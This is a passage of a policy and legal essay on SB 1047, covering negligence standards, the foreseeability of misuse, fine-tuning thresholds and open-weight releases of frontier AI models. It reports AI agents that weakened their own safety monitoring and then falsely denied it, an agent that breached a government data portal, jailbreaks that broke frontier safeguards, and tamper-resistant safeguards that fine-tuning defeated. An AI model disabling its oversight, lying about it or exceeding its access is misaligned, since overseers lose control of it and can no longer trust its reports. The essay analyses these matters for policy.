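This uncertainty can push a company into spending too much. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1.6%. The Hand test does not require it, because it would avert only $2 million in expected harm. But suppose Alder thinks that, after a disaster, a court would be 60% likely to decide that it should have had the safeguard. Without it, Alder faces expected damages of 2% × 60% × $500 million, or $6 million. If installing it would satisfy the court, Alder saves money by buying a precaution that costs more than it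 is worth to society. A company may also spend too little, because it cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages may be too weak where the possible harm is greatest.

Hand came to doubt that anyone could use his formula as a calculation. In the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he wrote that it meant applying "a quantitative test to an incommensurable subject-matter". He thought that only the cost of care could ever be estimated, and often not even that, and that the formula was useful, if at all, for showing which factor mattered most in a case. The legal scholar Richard Wright found that Hand mentioned the test in eleven opinions but did not use it to decide negligence in any of them. According to Wright, courts generally ask what people owe one another, given their rights and relationships, and rarely decide cases by comparing total costs and benefits.

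This history helps both sides. Alder could not have protected itself with a spreadsheet, but courts have always decided negligence cases without reliable probabilities, including cases about new machines and rare accidents. They can because many cases are clear. A developer that ran no tests for biological risk, or ignored an alarming result, would lose under any plausible set of numbers. The hard cases would involve a company that tested seriously, found ambiguous evidence and released the model anyway.

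More evidence would make those cases easier, but waiting for it is also risky. A California State Assembly analysis written after the veto quoted a warning that early precautions may prove unnecessary, while a sudden leap in capabilities could leave no time to act.

### What other developers do

If nobody can measure the risk, a court will probably look at what comparable companies did. Under SB 1047's third factor, courts would have compared a developer's protocol with its rivals' protocols.

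This would usually have helped a careful company. If Alder's four closest rivals all test whether their models help with biological weapons and hire outsiders to repeat the tests, Alder can do the same and show the court that it met its industry's standard. Alder could also learn that standard in advance by reading the published protocols.

But custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another opinion by Hand, a gale sank two coal barges that tugs were towing along the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, because radios were cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them. In *Carroll Towing* the Second Circuit cited an 1843 ruling that applied the same principle to an empty schooner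 that drifted into another ship in Provincetown Harbor, where leaving ships empty was the custom. It added that custom might control in some situations, such as whether an attendant must stay on a barge overnight.

An AI company could therefore take as much care as all its rivals and still lose a negligence case, if the whole industry had neglected an affordable precaution. This rule makes the standard less predictable, but without it the few frontier developers could, with little coordination, set their own legal standard by all writing weak protocols.

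The comparison with rivals could hurt a developer in other ways. If one wealthy rival adopts an expensive safeguard, a court may ask why everyone else didn't. Published protocols may omit important security details, so a company might learn only in court that its rivals were doing more. And a company with the most capable model may have nobody to compare itself with. Alder could have argued that a rival's precaution did not suit its own model, but it could not have known whether the argument would work.

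### Is there a usable baseline now?

A court deciding such a case in late 2026 would have more published guidance to consult than in 2024. Most of the leading developers have published safety frameworks that name the capabilities they test for and the safeguards required at each capability level. In July 2025 the European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, evaluate models before release, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse risks in January 2025, and a draft on benchmark testing of language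 models a year later.

None of this guidance binds a California court, but it could still inform a court's view of what was reasonable. The FTC's 2007 guidebook did not say that the law required any particular practice, yet the Third Circuit thought it could have helped Wyndham see that its security might be inadequate. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers, in Section 22603(i), to consider industry best practices and NIST's guidance. A developer that skipped a step common to its rivals' frameworks, the European code and the federal drafts would have had trouble calling the omission reasonable.

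The documents are much less useful on how much risk is acceptable. The European code lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The companies' frameworks set different thresholds, which the companies can change. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If several companies did that, industry custom would become less careful though the danger was unchanged, and a court would need *The T.J. Hooper* to hold them to a stricter standard. So a developer today has fairly good guidance on which tests to run and what to record, but little on whether an ambiguous result should stop a release.

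More detailed official guidance could narrow that gap, but the bill's opponents did not want it either. Andreessen Horowitz objected that courts and regulators often treat even non-binding state guidelines as indicators of what is reasonable. Anthropic similarly feared that officials would dictate safety practices. They were probably right that guidance would influence what counts as reasonable, and this is one of the main ways a general standard becomes specific enough to follow. The more exactly a legislature specifies which precautions are enough, the less freedom developers have to choose their own.

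## Can developers foresee how others will misuse their models?

A developer can take care only against dangers it can foresee, and SB 1047's opponents argued that misuse of a general-purpose model can't be foreseen. They usually added that developers can't stop misuse even when they expect it, and that the blame belongs to whoever commits it. Both of these claims could be true even if misuse is foreseeable. A hardware shop knows that some burglars buy crowbars, but it can't tell which customers they are, and hardly anyone would blame it for a burglary.

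The claim that misuse is unpredictable came largely from researchers. The August letter from eight organisations (NetChoice, 2024) was mostly about who controls how models are used and who is to blame for misuse. Its signatories objected that SB 1047 "regulates model development instead of misuse". They agreed with eight members of Congress that developers could not "completely control what end users do", and they wanted laws that hold "bad actors directly responsible".

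### Predicting misuse

Fei-Fei Li complained that developers would have to "predict every possible use of their model", and the Caltech researchers thought it virtually impossible to rule out every catastrophic use. Academics and students from nine California universities objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment" in a statement reported by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024).

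They had good reasons to worry. A drug company knows which disease its product treats, but a frontier model has no single purpose, and people may use the same model to draft a will or debug a power company's software. Its developer may not know everything it can do. Brookings defended the bill against its critics but accepted that a model's capabilities are hard to elicit fully and that the industry was still working out how to do it. If Alder's testers fail to get useful weapons advice out of its model, a more skilful user may still succeed.

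SB 1047, however, would have required a narrower prediction. Alder would have had to find out whether its model could give material help to someone making a weapon capable of mass casualties, but not to predict that a particular chemist would attack a particular city in 2028. Similarly, negligence law generally requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact sequence of events.

Many people who worked on these models thought developers could foresee misuse. AI company employees who supported the bill wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models can cause severe harms, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Their employers had already committed, at the Seoul AI Summit in May 2024, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and assess how close their models were to crossing them. Russell, Yu, Hinton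 and colleagues (2024), in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, cited that commitment against opponents who wanted the science to mature before the law required any testing. The commitment shows that the companies could name the dangers, though it doesn't prove that their tests work.

The critics had a better case against two other parts of the bill. One was the open-ended category of other harms "of comparable severity", because a developer can't design a test for a danger that nobody has described. The other was the limited duty exemption in early drafts. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024) said the exemption would make developers guarantee against misuse "even before training begins". Later that month, the Legislature removed the exemption but kept the open-ended category.

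### Preventing misuse

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers can't prevent misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model can't refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones.

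Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about biology. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about laboratory work, and a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists. Because the model lacks the context to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, they concluded that most defences must be outside the model, such as the filters that scan incoming email.

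SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded much of the misuse its opponents described. CalChamber (2024) told Newsom on 6 September that the definition included "automated phishing campaigns", but a campaign would have counted only if it caused catastrophic damage and the model had materially enabled it. The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could have found online.

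That exclusion was hard to draft. An earlier version of the bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this might not cover a robot that stabbed people, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee narrowed the exclusion to publicly accessible information but still called it imperfect, partly because it gave AI companies some of the legal protection that websites have for what their users post.

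After these exclusions, the bill still covered a model that carries out a serious attack itself, or guides someone through steps they could not have found elsewhere. A refusal built into the model is more useful in these cases, because fewer innocent people need such help. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves made an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful.

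The bill allowed developers to put some safeguards outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that a company hosting a model could detect misuse more easily by reviewing an account's past requests, perhaps hundreds of them, than by judging each request as it arrived. Alder could have included that kind of monitoring in its protocol, though it would not work for weights that people had downloaded.

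They also wanted testers to look for early warning of what attackers could do, and suspected that developers would rather not know. A company that builds the best hacking system it can from its own model may have to admit that it is releasing a hacking tool. This is an argument for outside testers. The bill did not require them, and its auditors would have checked only compliance. But it is also an argument for a legal duty to test, because without one, developers have less to explain if they don't look for dangerous capabilities.

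Andrew Ng (2024) pointed out in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that users regularly "jailbreak" closed models by finding prompts that get around their training to refuse. Safeguards were still failing in July 2026, when outside testers attacked four frontier models under identical conditions. They broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. No developer can promise that its safeguards will hold against everyone, but two of these companies had evidently built stronger ones than the other two, and SB 1047 would have directed courts to make that sort of comparison.

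### The 200,000-token problem

Fine-tuning made prevention harder still. As the Assembly privacy committee had pointed out, the original developer would answer for copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, although OpenAI's 50 to 100 examples, or up to about 200,000 tokens, could start to change a model's behaviour. Compared with the 13 trillion tokens reported for GPT-4's original training, the ratio is

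13,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 65,000,000.

So fine-tuning on one 65-millionth as much text as the original training used could begin to change the model. If fine-tuning takes about as much compute per token as the original training, the same ratio applies to compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the fine-tuning would take about 1.5 × 10^18 operations and cost roughly $1.50, at a dollar per 10^18 operations. The compute limit at which responsibility could pass to someone else was about 20 million times higher.

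No limit could have closed this gap. One low enough to catch every change in behaviour would have treated hobbyists as frontier developers, while one high enough to exempt them would have left the original developer responsible for almost everything others did with the model. The bill's defenders replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that responsibility would move to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. That was broadly right, but most people who modify a model spend far less.

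The ratio does not show that small modifications are unforeseeable, though. OpenAI's figure was for when behaviour begins to change, and a hundred examples are more likely to bring out something the model can already do than to teach it virology. If a change costs $1.50, Alder can also make it, in many variations, before anyone else gets the model. Its protocol had to account for such modifications anyway, and the sensible way to do that is to assume that somebody will remove the model's safeguards and to test it without them.

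CalChamber gave a harder example in its letter to Newsom. Perhaps years after a model's release, a third party could fine-tune it on data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer had deliberately left out. With $5 million and a good private dataset, the third party might create an ability that no test of the original model would have revealed. Alder could try a similar experiment, but it wouldn't have the same data and might not think of the same method.

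CalChamber asked whether releasing a model could be reasonable if its developer "cannot totally eliminate" the possibility that a third party will cause a critical harm. It could, because the bill prohibited only unreasonable risks. Alder could also argue that the harm came from the new data and that its model had not materially enabled it. But that argument might fail if the attacker could not have used the data without a model as capable as Alder's. This complaint applied to the final text better than any other complaint about misuse.

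### Who should answer for a criminal's act?

A developer that could have predicted and prevented a user's crime still did not commit it. In comments quoted by the Assembly privacy committee, CalChamber argued that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm". Andreessen Horowitz said that federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

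The law can hold two people responsible for the same harm. Two California Supreme Court cases show when an owner must guard against a stranger's misuse of a vehicle. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a car owner left the keys in the ignition, and a thief took the car and injured someone. The court held that the owner was not liable for the thief's driving. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a construction crew left an unlocked 26-ton bulldozer on a mesa overnight. Some young men who had been drinking started it, couldn't stop it and abandoned it, and it went over the edge and through a house. The court held that the owners had a duty to guard against meddlers, because a runaway bulldozer is extremely dangerous and people were likely to be tempted by it.

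A model that could help kill thousands of people has more in common with the bulldozer. But the young men did not mean to destroy a house, and courts have often been more reluctant to blame a defendant for someone else's deliberate crime. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a third person's act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what makes the defendant's conduct negligent, even if the act is a crime. It is still uncertain how courts would apply this rule to AI.

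Legislatures can also protect manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse. In 2005 Congress shielded gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of their products. A legislature could therefore choose to hold only the misuser liable, but SB 1047's opponents sometimes presented that rule as an existing general principle of law.

Relying on lawsuits against the misuser would work badly for catastrophes, because a person willing to cause mass casualties is unlikely to be deterred and could not pay $500 million in damages. Russell and colleagues argued that "somebody will bear the cost" and that it should be whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agreed. They thought developers morally ought to bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, but said there was no legal means of making them do so.

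### Regulating models or regulating uses

Ng proposed regulating what people do with AI and leaving the underlying technology alone. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, he wrote, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. There might be fewer guided bombs, but blenders and dialysis machines would be lost too. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* likewise recommended shifting the law's focus from developing models to applying them, and Newsom later made a version of this argument in his veto message.

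The comparison with motors is a good objection to a law that makes developers liable for every misuse, but liability under SB 1047 required a critical harm, a material contribution to it and a failure to take reasonable care. A bomb-maker can buy a suitable motor almost anywhere, so one manufacturer's precautions make little difference, and no manufacturer can build a motor that recognises a bomb. A developer, however, can train a model to refuse some requests, as Anthropic argued in its July letter.

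Ng's approach is probably better for most of AI's risks. A hospital that uses a model to read scans knows its patients, has a regulator and can test the model on the task it will perform. The developer knows much less about that hospital. But the approach depends on the user obeying the law. Russell and colleagues asked what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to inflict massive damage. In that case a regulator has no licence to refuse and no product to inspect, and the last law-abiding company involved may be the developer or the firm hosting its model. A state can regulate the hospital and also require the developer to test whether its model could help someone build weapons.

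### What developers have predicted since 2024

In August 2024 NetChoice and its allies called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" and noted that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Members of Congress also objected to the bill's focus on "speculative misuse" in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Since then, developers have made enough predictions for others to compare with later results. Many are in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that companies publish with new models.

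OpenAI and Anthropic both foresaw that their models might help people make biological weapons. In its *Deep research System Card* (February 2025), OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and expected them to do so soon. The same month, in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger protections. By July 2025 both companies had added such protections as a precaution, because they could no longer confidently rule out that their models would enable an attack, though neither had shown that they would. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Two months later it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached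 the higher threshold for help with novel ones.

These judgements do not give the probability of an attack. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tried to measure one part of that probability. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

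| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The difference in the first row is one person, four against five. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either reducing a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubling them.

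This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that information is only a small part of making a biological weapon, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. It provides little evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026. It also shows how hard it would be to apply Learned Hand's formula. A careful trial with 153 people left the effect of AI uncertain by a factor of more than three, and developers had released newer models by the time the results came out. A court would still need to know how many people might attempt an attack and how many of them would otherwise fail.

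Evidence on cyberattacks has changed much faster. SB 1047's drafters had listed attacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out itself, which no model could do reliably in 2024. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to compromise a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened that network and had not planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

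The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models can do, but not how often a criminal would succeed against a company with a security team. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute thought its results supported that rating. The developer's assessment and an outside test agreed about a dangerous capability before anyone had reported a catastrophe. The timing was much harder to predict, since models progressed from the small network to the hardest one in only about eight months.

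Better tests may not solve that problem. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic's November judgement about Mythos 5.2 and biology, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. A developer can therefore correctly expect a danger and still prepare for it too late. This is a reason to put safeguards in place before the evidence is conclusive, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for biology, though some of those safeguards will prove unnecessary.

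Some of the most surprising failures in 2026 happened without anyone misusing a model. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its own agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools), according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The incident fell far short of SB 1047's definition of critical harm.

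OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The general danger had been foreseen, since SB 1047's list of reportable incidents included both a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model. But OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for what these agents did.

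In cases like these, a developer can't shift the blame to a malicious customer. It can't blame the model in a California court either, because AB 316, the California Legislature's later *Artificial intelligence* defences law, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. An injured person would still have to prove negligence, and the argument would be about whether a reasonable developer that knew agents might interfere with their monitoring would have given them the access to do it.

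## Would the duty have discouraged the release of open-weight models?

A company that hosts its own model can correct a mistake after release. If Alder learns that customers are using its model to plan attacks on power grids, it can read the logs, close the accounts, retrain the model to refuse and, if that fails, switch it off. Once Alder has posted the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies other people hold, because it doesn't know who has them, can't make anyone install an update and can't get the copies back. Other people can also remove the model's safeguards. Brookings reported that a determined person could do this to the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

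A developer that posts weights has to take nearly all of its care before release. Many of SB 1047's opponents thought companies would find releasing weights too risky and keep them private.

### Why critics expected companies to stop

Few startups or universities can afford to train a large model, so they build on models that large companies give away. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that open-source developers rely on these companies and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for the companies to release weights. His comment was attached to Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues' *Open Letter* (2024), which asked for a veto. Meta mattered most because its Llama models were the best-known open-weight family. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, said that people had downloaded Llama 3 more than a million times and published over 600 modified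 versions.

Meta encouraged this fear. In June 2024 its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A news item, *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), reported his argument that developers would be liable for events they could not prevent, so they would stop releasing weights and the market would shrink to a handful of models. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but the decision to stop releasing Llama's weights would also have been Meta's, so the letter is better evidence than an outsider's prediction.

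Academics worried about losing access to open-weight models. In *Fortune*, Li (2024) asked how universities could train students without them. Joseph Gonzalez of UC Berkeley, who signed the veto letter, said safety research needed them too. Firefox maker Mozilla, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face (2024) said regulators can test an open model more easily than a closed one. They wanted the law to divide responsibility according to who could prevent a harm. In a separate *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla said the bill would make AI less safe by concentrating it further in a few large companies.

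These predictions have some support in economics. A startup that builds a successful medical product on Llama keeps the profit, and Meta earns little or nothing from it. If Meta must pay for the harm its weights cause but can't charge for their benefits, it may withhold a model whose release would benefit society overall. Negligence law reduces this problem, because a developer is liable only for unreasonable risks, and a court can consider the social value of open release in deciding what is reasonable. But Meta could not know how a court would weigh the benefits to thousands of researchers against a small chance of catastrophe, and it might decide that releasing a free product wasn't worth the risk of a lawsuit.

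The duty would not have taken away any model that people already had. Wiener pointed out in July 2024 that no publicly released model had been trained with 10^26 operations, so the dispute was about future releases.

### The shutdown dispute

Li objected mainly to the "kill switch". She wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded models if they feared that someone might delete them.

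The bill was unclear when she wrote. Since June, its definition of "full shutdown" had covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. But the same definition listed "a covered model" without mentioning control. Andreessen Horowitz concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down every covered model, including those it had released. Wiener had already said that the June amendment made it "crystal clear" that the requirement ended when a model left the developer's possession.

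Brookings thought the wording could support either view. Wiener's reading fits the whole definition better, since it would have been pointless to exempt released copies in one line and include them in another. But Andreessen Horowitz was right that the text did not state what he claimed. In August the Legislature added "controlled by a developer" to the disputed line, which fully answered Li's objection. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had told her in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement did not cover models outside the developer's control. Thezvi observed that open-weight developers had in effect won a special exemption from a safety rule, and worried about what would happen if someone needed to shut down such a model.

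Andreessen Horowitz also compared a kill switch to a backdoor in encryption, which hackers could exploit. The bill did not require a switch built into the weights, where this would be a serious flaw. Alder could have complied by being able to turn off its own servers. Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups might suddenly lose a model if the state forced its developer to shut it down. This applies mainly to customers of hosted models, because a startup running its own copy of the weights could have kept using it.

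The one exception was the shutdown duty on cloud providers, which extended to any model that a very large customer was running, including a downloaded one. Few startups rent that much computing power, and the bill did not say when a provider must shut a model down.

Wiener later dropped the requirement. According to the California State Assembly, the July 2025 draft of his next AI safety bill, SB 53, called on developers only to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control.

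### The duties that covered other people's copies

Wiener argued that the amendments limiting key requirements to models "controlled by the developer" had answered open-source concerns, as the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. This was true of some requirements. The final text of the California Legislature's bill left others without that limit:

| Duty | Only for copies the developer controls? |
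|---|---|
| Protect against theft and misuse | Yes |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Yes |
| Test whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk | No |
| Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before release | No |
| Take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model | No, but only as far as reasonably possible |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No |
| File a yearly statement of compliance | Yes for derivatives, unclear for the original model |

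The requirement in the last row has the same drafting problem as the June shutdown clause. The developer had to file statements for as long as "the covered model" or any derivatives it controlled remained in public use. If "the covered model" includes copies on other people's computers, Alder might have had to file every year until the last user stopped using it.

The duty to provide safeguards was much more important. Alder could not meet it just by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone with the weights could reverse that training. If the model gave no material help with a critical harm even without its safeguards, Alder could release the weights. If it did give such help, Alder could release them only if it had a safeguard that survived modification or a good reason to think the remaining risk was small.

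Wiener was therefore wrong to write that the bill "does nothing to stifle" open-source development. Brookings admitted that a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions, but said this mattered only if existing negligence law did not already require the same care. Thezvi also expected the bill to prevent some open releases and saw that as a benefit. He argued that if the duty burdened open models more than closed ones, that would be because open models were more dangerous.

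This is a good answer for a model that is clearly dangerous, but a weaker one for a model whose risks are uncertain. Alder could release such a model on its own servers, watch how people used it and add restrictions later. It could not add them after releasing the weights, so a careful company might withhold a model that would have turned out to be harmless. The bill would have discouraged those releases too, and nobody can say how many there would have been.

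Representative Zoe Lofgren preferred to wait for evidence. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she cited advice to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. The best argument for requiring tests before release is that monitoring can't undo a release, even if it can show when the next one would be dangerous.

The state would have had trouble enforcing the duty before an open-weight model was released. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from a nonprofit that supported the bill, explained that a court could order a developer to fix a serious vulnerability before it continued distributing a model. That remedy works for a hosted model, but for open weights the state would have had to sue before release, and the developer's first statement of compliance was not due until 30 days after release. The Attorney General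 could have read the published protocol earlier, but would probably have learned the test results too late.

Two smaller complaints no longer applied to the final bill. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that guidelines from a planned advisory committee on open-source AI could only add to developers' burdens. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had called the bill's definition of open-source AI too narrow. The final bill did not define the term, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* lists no such committee. Open-source developers kept one of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models.

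### The missing fine-tunes

Developers also objected to being held responsible for what other people added to their models. They had most reason to object in the spring of 2024. The March draft analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after fine-tuning. Brookings noted that under the May draft, a second company could alter a model indefinitely without becoming responsible for it. Wiener told Bloomberg Law, in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), that he would protect open-source developers whose models others had substantially fine-tuned. The June and August amendments did this by setting a point at which responsibility passed to the fine-tuner.

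The August text also created the drafting gap for cheap fine-tunes mentioned earlier. Read literally, and together with the definition of a covered model, Section 22602(f)(3) gives this result:

| Cost of fine-tuning | Up to 3 × 10^25 operations | More than 3 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| More than $10 million | Derivative: the original developer is responsible | New covered model: the fine-tuner is responsible |
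| $10 million or less | Neither | Neither |

Almost every fine-tune belongs in the bottom left cell. The 600 versions of Llama 3 would probably belong there too if Llama 3 had been large enough for the bill to cover.

Lawyers who summarised the bill seem not to have noticed the problem. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed fine-tuned models as derivatives without mentioning the $10 million floor. Winston & Strawn's *Navigating California’s SB 1047* (2024) cited the subsection in a heading but explained only the definition of a covered model. The *Section-By-Section Summary* called a derivative any "copy of or modified version of a covered model". The drafters probably intended this definition, but the bill's wording is different.

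A court could not have repaired the clause just by ignoring the dollar figure. That would have made the original developer responsible for the bottom left cell but not the bottom right, which matters once computing costs less than about 33 cents per 10^18 operations. At 20 cents, for example, fine-tuning with 4 × 10^25 operations would cost $8 million, too little for the result to count as a new covered model, but would use too much compute for it to count as a derivative. To close both gaps, a court would have had to read the clause as covering every fine-tuned copy that falls short of being a new covered model. The bill's instruction to construe it liberally would have supported that reading, but a developer could have replied that the Legislature included the dollar figure deliberately.

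Other clauses would have covered part of the gap:

- Section 22602(f)(4) made any copy "combined with other software" a derivative. Most fine-tuned models run inside an application, so the state could have argued that they qualified this way. Alder would have answered that this reading makes the specific rule for fine-tuning pointless.
- The safety protocol had to explain how Alder's tests dealt with later modifications, and the bill's definition of these included fine-tuning at any price.
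- The ban on release applied if the original model itself posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm. A model that anyone could turn into a weapons adviser for a few dollars would arguably do so.

So even on the literal reading, Alder would have had to test what cheap fine-tuning could do to its model. It could have argued that it had no duty to build safeguards for the resulting copies or to make harm traceable to them. If accepted, this argument would have given open-weight developers much of the protection they had asked for, apparently by accident. But a court might well have rejected it, so a cautious company would not have relied on it when deciding whether to post its weights.

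### Open releases after the veto

Meta became less open even though the bill never took effect. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that Meta could afford to give models away because selling access to them was not its business. A year later, he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. In April 2026 Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without its weights.

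California imposed no duty of care on frontier developers during this period. Commercial motives are the more likely explanation. Meta was spending far more on AI than before, and giving away its best model would have helped its competitors. Zuckerberg's stated concern about safety may also have been sincere. Fear of liability could have contributed, since ordinary negligence law applied throughout. There is no direct evidence that it did, though companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice.

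Regulation can influence such decisions, though. Lofgren mentioned in her letter that Meta had recently decided not to release in Europe its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. This is evidence that legal uncertainty can delay or restrict a release, but only weak evidence about the effect of a duty limited to catastrophic harm.

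In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release for more safety tests because weights "can't be pulled back". OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the most important tests. The researchers assumed that a capable attacker would modify the model, so they fine-tuned it to be as good as they could make it at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. The modified model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models but did not greatly extend what they could already do.

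SB 1047 would have required a test of this kind, and OpenAI showed that a company could run one and still release an open-weight model. But that release was an easier case than a frontier release would be, because OpenAI kept its strongest models closed. It had a commercial reason to do so, since it sells access to them.

The bill would not have applied to gpt-oss. OpenAI reported that training the larger version took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost a few million dollars to rent. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released with open weights in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. These were two of the most influential open releases after the veto, and both were far below the bill's $100 million threshold. The duty could have discouraged only the largest releases, which Meta's critics and defenders had in mind but few companies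 were making.

By 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers. The reason is probably commercial here too, since free weights attract foreign customers who may not trust these companies with their data. American startups and researchers kept access to capable open models, as Li had wanted, but the models increasingly came from foreign companies.

These models would also have complicated a lawsuit under SB 1047. If an attacker used Alder's weights but could have done the same damage with a Chinese model, Alder could argue that its release had not materially enabled the harm. Alder might also use the exclusion for publicly accessible information, but only if the Chinese model was below the bill's thresholds. A developer that released the world's most capable open model could not use either argument for harm that required abilities only its model had.

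### Safeguards that survive modification

Open release would be much easier to reconcile with a duty of care if safeguards survived later fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported a training method that preserved safeguards through hundreds of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then found that small changes to the attack could defeat this and similar defences. A developer that had relied on the first result would have overestimated its model's safety.

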